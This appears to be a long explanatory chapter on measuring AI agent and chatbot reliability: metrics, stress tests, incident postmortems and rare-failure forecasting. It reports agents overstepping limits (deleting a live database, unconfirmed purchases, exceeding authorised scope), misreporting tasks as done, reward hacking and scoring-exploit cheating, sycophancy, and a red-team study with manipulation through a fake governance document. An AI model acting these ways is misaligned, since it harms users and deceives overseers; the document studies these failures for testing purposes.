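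An operator who cannot remove a weakness can try to make it harder to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while adversaries are still learning to beat it, which would remove the fixed target that all these attacks relied on. Keeping the program private may help less, because people have used the ring strategy, first found by attacking the open-source KataGo, to beat the closed-source FineArt.

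## AI agents: the same success rate, different reliability

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, a program that runs code, or an airline's booking system. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. A chatbot's wrong answer does no damage until somebody relies on it, but an agent can mistakenly cancel a booking or delete a file before anyone checks.

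People usually judge agents by their success rate, the share of test tasks they complete. Testers often run each task only once, so the rate doesn't show whether an agent that completed a task would complete it again.

### Two agents with a 90% success rate

Two hypothetical agents each succeed in 90% of runs. One, the patchy agent, always fails the same tenth of its tasks and always completes the rest. The other, the erratic agent, has a 10% chance of failing on every attempt at any task.

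Repeating each task separates them. *Pass^k* is the share of tasks that an agent completes in all k of k runs, and *pass@k* is the share that it completes in at least one of them. If an agent completes a task with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of k successes in a row is pᵏ. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For eight runs, this gives:

| | Patchy agent | Erratic agent |
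|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Pass^8 | 90% | 43% |
| Pass@8 | 90% | Over 99.99% |

A programmer whose automated tests can tell working code from broken code may care most about pass@8, because one success in eight attempts is enough. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds needs something closer to pass^8, because each refund takes effect immediately and the airline can't choose the best of eight attempts.

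The patchy agent is easier to manage if somebody knows which tasks it fails, because a person can take those over. If nobody knows, the same customers will get bad service every time, like the patient groups that a medical model fails. A second attempt would raise the erratic agent's success rate to 99%, but only if someone notices the first failure and that failure has done no lasting harm.

Pass^k also doesn't measure the chance of finishing a long job. If a job consists of eight different tasks picked at random, both agents have a 43% chance of completing all eight, because each task has a one-in-ten chance of being one the patchy agent can't do.

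### Measuring more than success

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. An earlier version of the study covered 14 models.

The researchers used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require steps such as browsing the web, reading files and running code. The other set is 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated airline customer and can change bookings in a database. The agent passes a τ-bench task only if the database ends up in the correct state, so it can't pass just by claiming to have made the change.

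Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where possible, the researchers turned off the random sampling that normally determines a language model's choice of words. Results can still vary because the order of calculations can change on a busy server, which can slightly alter the numbers the model computes.

They then ran the tasks under three kinds of changed conditions:

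- *Rewording.* Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote five new versions of each instruction, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users.
- *Faults.* With a probability of 0.2, a tool call ran into a simulated fault, such as a timeout, a server error or a truncated response.
- *Changed formats.* Tools used different field names and wrote dates and times differently, without changing the information.

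Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Most dimensions have several measures, all scored from 0 to 1.

*Consistency* asks whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task, its outcome consistency is

(2p̂ − 1)²,

averaged over all tasks. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The patchy agent would score 1. The erratic agent would score 0.64 over very many runs, but about 0.71 on average over five, because some tasks would look steadier than they are. Other consistency measures compare the agent's actions, their order, and how much time and money each run takes.

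*Robustness* compares success under changed conditions with success under normal ones:

success rate under changed conditions / normal success rate,

with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

*Predictability* asks whether an agent knows when it has failed. After each task, the researchers asked it for its confidence c, from 0 to 1, that it had succeeded. With y equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score is

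1 − average of (c − y)².

This is the Brier score from weather forecasting, subtracted from 1 so that higher is better. If both invented agents always gave a confidence of 90%, they would score 0.91. Their confidence would match their success rate exactly, but users couldn't tell from it which tasks had gone wrong. A patchy agent that gave 0% for its failures and 100% for its successes would score 1.

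*Safety* covers how often an agent breaks rules and how bad the consequences are:

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

Minor violations have a severity of 0.25, medium ones have 0.5 and the worst have 1. GPT-4o read the record of each run and judged what the agent had done wrong.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety.

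### What the scores look like now

The researchers keep an updated dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. In late November 2026 the 15 agents had success rates from 16.7% to 80.0%, and these scores:

| Measure | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Similar mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Similar order of actions | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
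| Success under injected faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Success with changed formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Success with reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Confidence matches success rate | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Confidence separates successes from failures | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The medians include models from 2024, so they understate what the newest agents can do.

With five runs per task, an outcome score of 0.87 means that roughly 14% to 20% of tasks had a mixture of successes and failures, while a score of 0.55 means that roughly 47% to 70% did. The agent that scored 0.87 succeeded in 79% of runs. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have scored only about 0.47. Its failures were therefore fairly concentrated, with many of the same tasks going wrong each time.

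That would be good news if the agents could identify those tasks. The last row of the table gives the AUC, the measure used for the sepsis alerts, where 0.5 is chance. The agent with the highest success rate, 80%, scored 0.54, so its confidence was almost useless for deciding which results a person should check. Newer models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but Rabanser and colleagues found no general progress in telling which attempts had failed. This ability mostly improved on the airline tasks but stagnated or got worse on GAIA.

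The agents were better at repeating the same kinds of action than at repeating them in the same order. The researchers see this as a limit in planning. The changing order matters to an auditor who has to check what an agent did or an engineer who has to undo it, but less to someone who only wants a correct answer.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable, though they gained less in reliability than in success rate. On the airline tasks, recent models broke far fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

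Their main conclusion is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Between the lowest and highest scores on the dashboard, the success rate rises from 17% to 80%, while the overall reliability score rises from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability still lags when measured by distance from a perfect score, but the gap is smaller. The failure rate falls by about three quarters, while the reliability shortfall falls by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13.

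### A mild test of faults

Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 under injected faults, but only two did so with reworded instructions. The researchers call this counterintuitive, since a server error seems a more serious problem than a typo. The gap may be partly because the fault test was easy.

In the pseudocode that accompanies the study, the code that creates a fault also retries the call up to three times before the agent sees an error. These retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The chance that a call ends in a lasting fault is therefore

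0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

or about 2%. An agent that makes ten calls has a 19% chance of meeting at least one such fault. If every simulated fault had reached the agent, that chance would have been 89%. The high scores show that agents cope with an occasional failed call, but say little about what they do when a service stays down all afternoon.

The rewording test has a different weakness. It works only if the new instruction describes exactly the same task, which is hard to guarantee when a language model writes it. In one example from the study, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One reworded version is to find the population of Paris, which removes part of the agent's work. Other versions might accidentally make a task harder, and some of the lost accuracy would then come from the added difficulty rather than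 the change in wording.

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite pattern. The researchers tested two agents, one running GPT-5-mini and the other Kimi K2, on programming, data processing and calls to software functions. When they reworded the instructions, pairs of runs usually agreed on success or failure, with consistency scores from 0.75 to 0.90, but changes to the tools and data did more damage.

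The worst failure came when the Kimi agent had to write function calls in XML instead of JSON, two common formats for structured data. Its success rate fell to 0.1%. Its XML had mismatched tags and missing brackets, although identical calls succeeded in JSON. In another test, the agent had to fetch the description of a programming problem from a simulated issue tracker instead of being given it in its instructions. Its success rate fell to about 25%, with a wide margin of error. It used nearly the same mix of actions as before, but in a very different order.

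Both studies can be right because they tested different changes. Rabanser and colleagues changed names and date styles in the data, and their software translated the new parameter names back before carrying out a call. Raj and colleagues made one agent write in a format it handled badly. They tested only two agents, so their results don't show that most agents would fail this way, but they do show that a high score for changed formats covers only the changes somebody tried. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes were limited and call for tests that can generate many more.

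None of these changes came from an opponent, so the scores are weak evidence of how the agent would perform against an attacker that adapts to it, like the one trained to beat KataGo.

### A reliability score is also an average

The study was meant to look behind a single success rate, but its overall score can hide differences in the same way. Two agents on the dashboard share an overall score of 0.80:

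| | Agent ranked 7th | Agent ranked 8th |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50.3% | 62.2% |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Success with reworded instructions | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Overall reliability | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A company whose customers type their own requests would probably care about the rewording score, while one that sends the same standard request thousands of times would care more about repeated runs. Neither can get the figure it needs from the overall score. An independent review on the preprint site PREreview also criticises the equal weighting and says the study offers too little guidance on choosing other weights. Rabanser and colleagues advise users to look at the individual measures.

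An agent can also get a high reliability score by failing consistently. The least accurate agent succeeded in only 16.7% of runs, but its outcome consistency was 0.80, higher than that of ten other agents. Robustness has the same problem, because an agent that rarely succeeds can still score well if its success rate barely falls when conditions change. This follows from the decision to measure reliability separately from ability, so the scores are useful only alongside the success rate.

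Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because violations are rare but can be severe. An agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%, and averaging safety with consistency and robustness would hide that risk. They recommend treating safety as a hard limit, so that a good score elsewhere can't make up for any fall in it.

Scoring safety separately is the right decision, but the safety score is also an average. An agent that does the worst possible harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks. A buyer who wants to enforce a hard limit would have to count the worst violations directly.

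The severity scale also needs careful reading. GPT-4o rated each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions described ratings from 6 to 8 as high severity and gave exposure of personal data as an example. But the researchers counted these ratings as medium when calculating the score, with a weight of only 0.5. For the median agent on the dashboard, violations had an average weight of 0.53. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but "moderate" can include a leak of personal data. PREreview adds that nobody has established how reliable the AI judge is.

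### Small samples and leaked answers

With only 26 airline tasks, an 80% success rate has a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Running each task five times doesn't add new tasks. For the patchy agent, it wouldn't narrow the margin at all, since every repeat would give the same result.

The sample is too small to rule out rare violations. If an agent completed all 130 runs without one, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its violation rate at about 2.3%. If a violation depended on the task and recurred every time the agent attempted it, only the 26 separate tasks would count, and the limit would rise to about 11.5%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that even the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their mix of difficulty, and the judge. It also notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are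 catastrophic. A small sample can easily miss the catastrophic ones.

Tests of agents also contain errors. The airline set had 50 tasks, but other researchers found faults in 24 of them, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues dropped these 24. On the remaining tasks, agents succeeded more often and their confidence looked better, because correct solutions were no longer marked wrong.

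GAIA had the opposite fault, because agents could find the answers. The Princeton researchers report that agents had access to a file containing the correct answer to each question. Agents also found copies of the questions and answers online, and often went straight to them. File paths included the benchmark's name, which could reveal to a model that it was being tested. The researchers fixed all three problems for the final version. They also added a missing software component whose absence had made agents fail every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet, whatever the model's ability.

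The original formula for outcome consistency was also wrong. It gave a score of 0 to any task with mixed results, so four successes in five counted the same as an almost even split. In *New Paper*, their plain-language summary of the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. Those figures are too low for the measure they intended, but they do show the share of tasks that gave the same result all five times. The correction changed the numbers but not the general conclusion. Four outsiders had spotted the error independently, which is a good argument for publishing formulas and data.

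### Would the scores have prevented real incidents?

Rabanser and colleagues mention three failures of deployed systems. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, bought something without asking the user to confirm. A New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The researchers conclude that systematic testing with their measures could have identified each weakness before release.

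They made that claim in hindsight and did not test any of the three systems. For Replit, they suggest checking whether the ban on deleting the database still held under different wording. This is sensible, but a tester would first have had to think of giving an agent a database, forbidding it to delete anything, and rewording the ban. A set of airline booking tasks would not have exposed the problem. For the New York chatbot, they suggest that repeated questions would have produced inconsistent answers, but a chatbot can give the same illegal advice every time and score 1 for consistency. Testers can use the measures to decide what sort of problem to look for, but they still have to choose the right task.

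A better test of the claim would be to score agents before release and then check whether agents with low scores have more incidents. Incident counts would have to be adjusted for how much people use each agent and what it has permission to do.

An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, so one could argue for ignoring reliability and waiting for accuracy to improve. At a 99.9% success rate, even the erratic agent would have a pass^8 of 99.2%. Rabanser and colleagues accept this logic, but they think agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that. They acknowledge that a straight-line projection of their data reaches perfect reliability within about three years, but they don't believe it, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard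 as the one before.

How much an agent's consistency matters depends on who checks its work. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can tolerate an inconsistent assistant, and a writer looking for ideas may prefer one that gives different answers each time. An agent that sends payments overnight needs to be more consistent, because no one reviews the payments before they go out.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

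METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a different headline metric for agents, the *50% time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

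A model with a 16-hour horizon would fail half of its attempts at tasks of that length, so it can't be relied on to do two days' work. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, the length at which four attempts in five succeed, which must be shorter if success falls as tasks get longer.

An agent can meet a higher success rate only on shorter tasks, and how much shorter depends on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever the task becomes twice as long. If it succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, it would succeed 80% of the time (odds of four to one) on 4-hour tasks, 99% on tasks of about 10 minutes, and 99.9% on tasks of about one minute. Real success rates may fall differently, and few tests contain enough tasks to measure rates as high as 99.9%. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know how long a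 task can be before the failure rate exceeds what they can accept, which is rarely 50%.

An 80% success rate, like a 50% one, doesn't show which of the two invented agents a model resembles. A model with an 80% success rate on four-hour tasks may complete the same 80% of them every time, or it may have an 80% chance of completing each one. To find out which, testers have to run each task several times and report its results separately.

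The time horizon also depends on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of counting cheating, and did not consider the figures robust. For example, a model might succeed honestly in five of ten attempts at a task, fail in three, and pass in two by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if testers discard those attempts. Someone interested in what the model is able to do might discard them, but for someone who wants to give it work, a faked result is at least as bad as a failure because it looks finished.

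### Letting people try to break the agents

For the exploratory study *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory environment, without a fixed set of tasks. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, files, memory that lasted between conversations, and the ability to run commands on a computer. The researchers made both ordinary and hostile requests.

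The study describes eleven cases, in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive commands. Some used up computing resources without limit, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. According to an opinion piece in Mint by the chief economic adviser to the Indian government, there were six agents, and one of the failures was a loop that ran for nine days. He also describes how someone used a fake governance document to gain hidden influence over an agent across several sessions, which a test that starts each task with an empty memory could not have found.

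In several cases, agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. An operator who relied on those reports would see a high success rate and an empty incident log. Checking the database avoids this problem in the airline tasks, but many real jobs have no such record of the correct result.

The Mint article treats the eleven cases as successful break-ins and argues that companies should not deploy agents widely in high-stakes settings before much longer testing of this kind. The evidence supports longer testing, but it gives no failure rate, which is also true of other searches for failures. The researchers report some of their failed attempts, but calculating a rate would require a count of all attempts and an estimate of how often ordinary users do similar things. The eleven cases could now become fixed tests, each run many times on new agents.

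### A test that stopped a release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October 2026. In September it shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

In the Princeton study's terms, this is a safety failure, and OpenAI treated it roughly as Rabanser and colleagues recommend, as a violation that good results elsewhere could not offset. An agent may complete a task perfectly and still use an account or change a file without permission, and that run would still count towards its success rate.

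The decision shows that a stress test can outweigh a commercial plan, at least when the company running the test takes the result seriously. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the decision was right. By withholding the model, OpenAI avoided whatever damage it would have done, but nobody can compare the test's prediction with how often the model oversteps in ordinary use.

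## Chatbots: failures that release tests and usage figures missed

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of a bad test result. In April 2025, it had launched an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, largely because its test results were good, but had to withdraw it within days. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

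### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company made before the launch. OpenAI ran the new version on prepared questions covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Judging by their ratings, preferences and usage, these users seemed to like it.

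In-house experts also spend time talking to each new model. Some said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI relied on its good figures over the experts' vague impression, and later called this the wrong decision.

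The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault because people tend to like being agreed with, so ratings could rise as the flattery got worse. Training had also encouraged flattery, because the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals. The developer then used similar ratings to help decide whether to launch the model. A model trained to win approval should score well on such ratings whether or not its advice has improved.

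The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing the changes one at a time could not have revealed this combined effect.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since added sycophancy to its launch tests. It also said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good.

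Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often the experts had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so we can't tell how much weight their unease deserved. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch to find out what was bothering them, which would have been much less disruptive than a public withdrawal.

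### Three faults behind one set of complaints

In August 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about worse answers. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces them to three faults in the systems that run the models:

| Fault | Began | Fix or withdrawal began | What went wrong |
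|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | 4 September | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| Compiler fault | 25–26 August | 4 September | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word |

The misrouting affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally misrouted more requests. The share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. In an earlier status notice, which Willison quoted, Anthropic had mentioned only "a small percentage" of Sonnet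 4 requests, though it said the impact had grown from 29 August.

A small share of requests can affect a large share of users. Suppose 1,000 people send 50 requests each and 400 of those requests, or 0.8%, go wrong. If the errors fall at random, about 330 people get at least one bad answer, and most of them get only one. If each person always uses the same server, eight people get 50 bad answers each, with the same 0.8% error rate. Anthropic's system was between these two cases, because a follow-up message was likely to go to the same server as the previous message.

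The faults were hard to separate because each produced different symptoms, at different rates, on different platforms. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and also offers it through Amazon and Google. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and neither service had the other two faults, so some customers complained while others saw nothing unusual. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a routine traffic change.

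The compiler fault was especially confusing because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could come or go depending on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Privacy rules also limited their access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

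Anthropic says its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the results were noisy. As a rough illustration of the noise, suppose a model gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong server and all of those answers were wrong, the score would fall by only 0.64 points. To detect a fall of that size reliably, testers would need about 60,000 questions before the change and another 60,000 after it.

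At 16%, the same assumption gives a fall of 13 points, which anyone would notice if the test questions were routed the same way as users' requests. Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users to catch errors like this one. It also developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one and added a check for unexpected characters.

There is little systematic evidence on how common such unnoticed failures are. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 public incidents with verifiable sources and found that existing monitoring had missed 53% of them. This is one independent researcher's count, and it can't include failures that nobody has noticed.

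### A calculation presented as a search

More recently, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward during training in a way its designers didn't intend. It was the most frequent misaligned behaviour OpenAI measured in four releases of its GPT-5 series, and the only new kind of misalignment it found in the ChatGPT traffic it studied.

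A user could get the right sum this way and have no reason to complain, so complaints would not reliably show how often it happened. OpenAI later concluded that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found the behaviour before release.

### Thousands of test prompts and millions of conversations

The misrouted requests and the flattery were common enough for users to notice. Rarer failures may not show up in either tests or complaints. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations will happen about 500 times a week, yet a test of 3,000 conversations would have a 99.7% chance of missing it.

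Running each prompt once also hides how close a model came to failing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse them, without trying to trick the models. When each model gave its single most predictable answer, four of the five answered no more than 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Angell and colleagues then collected 10,000 randomly varied answers to each request. The share of requests that received at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74% for one Llama model, and from 0.3% to 18% for the safest model.

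The models' ranking also changed with the number of answers. The Llama model gave harmful first answers to fewer requests than a Qwen model did, but after 1,000 answers per request, it had given harmful answers to more requests. A buyer who expects many people to send similar requests might therefore choose a different model from a buyer who looks only at first answers.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

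Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. It relies on each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, which differs enormously between prompts. The method has five steps:

1. Draw m test prompts from the same source as the prompts expected in use.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability p. Testers can collect many answers, or use the model's own word probabilities to calculate how likely a particular answer is.
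3. Keep the ten highest values. The highest represents the worst of m prompts, the second highest the worst of m/2, and the tenth highest the worst of m/10.
4. Convert each value to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot it against the logarithm of the number of prompts it represents. Fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

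The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for their scores. If they are right, the highest elicitation probability among n prompts follows

−ln p = C / nᵏ,

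where C and k are constants that the line determines.

In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The tenth highest elicitation probability is 1 in a million and the highest is 1 in 10,000. As n rises from 100 to 1,000, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so it shrinks by a factor of 1.5. If it keeps shrinking by that factor with every tenfold increase, the forecast is:

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
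|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

If the developer ran each of the 1,000 prompts once, the model would almost certainly pass. But if the line holds, sending 100,000 prompts once each would produce at least one harmful answer about 12% of the time. Averaging the elicitation probabilities of the test prompts would have put that chance below 2%, because most of the risk comes from prompts too rare to appear in a sample of 1,000.

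The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the true factor were 1.4 instead of 1.5, the worst of 100,000 prompts would have a probability of 1 in 110. If it were 1.6, the probability would be 1 in 37.

### How far off the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using requests written by another model for dangerous chemical and biological information. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, then checked them against much larger sets. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table converts their average errors into factors, so 10 means a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

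| What they forecast | Ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one target answer (from 1,000 requests) | 20 | 300 |

In the first row, 72% of the forecasts from the ten highest scores were within a factor of ten. For the average error to be a factor of 50, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Even so, the average gap between forecast and actual probability was below 0.02, because most of the probabilities were tiny.

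The direction of an error also matters because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The method based on the ten highest scores underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses every other harmful answer. In a smaller trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers collected 100 to 500 answers per request and counted those that contained a key term. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5. Counting answers this way is more realistic, but the results are probably easier to forecast, because a few hundred answers can reveal only fairly high probabilities. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

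### What the forecast takes for granted

The method assumes that the prompts a model receives after release come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues varied the number of prompts but not the kind. But users find new uses for a model, and attackers learn from failed attempts. Cisco's 2026 comparison of models found that failure rates and the models' ranking changed when attackers persisted over several turns. A forecast based on single prompts does not cover such conversations.

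Another problem is that the researchers tested forecasts only for sets up to 1,000 times as large as the sample. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked a forecast that far out. The researchers think the method could extend to billions of prompts, which would need "only" a slightly longer line on the graph. In one of their applications, though, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the bias grew as they extrapolated further.

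The line is also fitted to only ten points, so a second sample of prompts could give a noticeably different forecast. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, add that the pattern may mainly reflect differences among the prompts in a collection, and to a lesser extent how a model's answers vary in a given situation. If so, a developer would have to fit a new line for each source of prompts.

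### Later tests and rival methods

Angell and colleagues provide partial support. For the first step, they used importance sampling to estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, which took 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain repetition but requires access to the model's internal workings. They then used the estimates for 30% of 7,725 requests to predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were close.

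That is a much easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the second set was only a little over twice the size of the first. The 7,725 requests were also made by rewording each of 309 originals 25 times, then divided at random between the two sets. Most of the "unseen" requests therefore shared an original with requests in the first set.

The rewordings were ordinary paraphrases, with no attempt to deceive the model, yet they changed elicitation probabilities by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimated probability rose from about 1 in 8 million for the original request to 28% for the most harmful of its 25 rewordings. A developer who tests only one wording of each dangerous request could easily miss one that elicits a harmful response.

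Pernice and Aranguri estimate the rate of rare failures in a safe model by studying less safe versions of it, in which those failures are common, and extrapolating. On one small model, this identified which requests would eventually get a harmful answer as well as simply repeating each request did, with up to 30 times fewer answers. They acknowledge that the trend is only an observed regularity and may not hold elsewhere.

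*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how often a model's answers run far too long or repeat themselves. The method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial systems. A program keeps the fraction of prompts that produced the most extreme answers, generates similar prompts, and repeats the process. If it keeps a tenth each time, and after three rounds 30% of the prompts produce answers that cross the chosen threshold, the estimated probability of such an answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

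That probability applies to prompts that the program assembles from word fragments by a fixed mathematical rule, and people don't write prompts that way. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use. Researchers can use the figures to rank models under identical conditions, but the figures varied substantially with the rule used to generate the prompts.

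### Replaying real conversations

Developers can get realistic prompts more directly from the conversations that people had with the previous model. OpenAI removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counts how many replies show each kind of misbehaviour.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared such forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. In the same categories, forecasts based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before, got the direction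 right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.4 without looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Many rates had barely changed, so that assumption was hard to beat. The simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

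The largest error was for calculator hacking, a problem OpenAI already knew about. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, such as how the web tools behaved. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

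The comparison leaves out ChatGPT business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data. The simulation also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 500 million messages a week, a failure just below that rate would occur about 2,500 times.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

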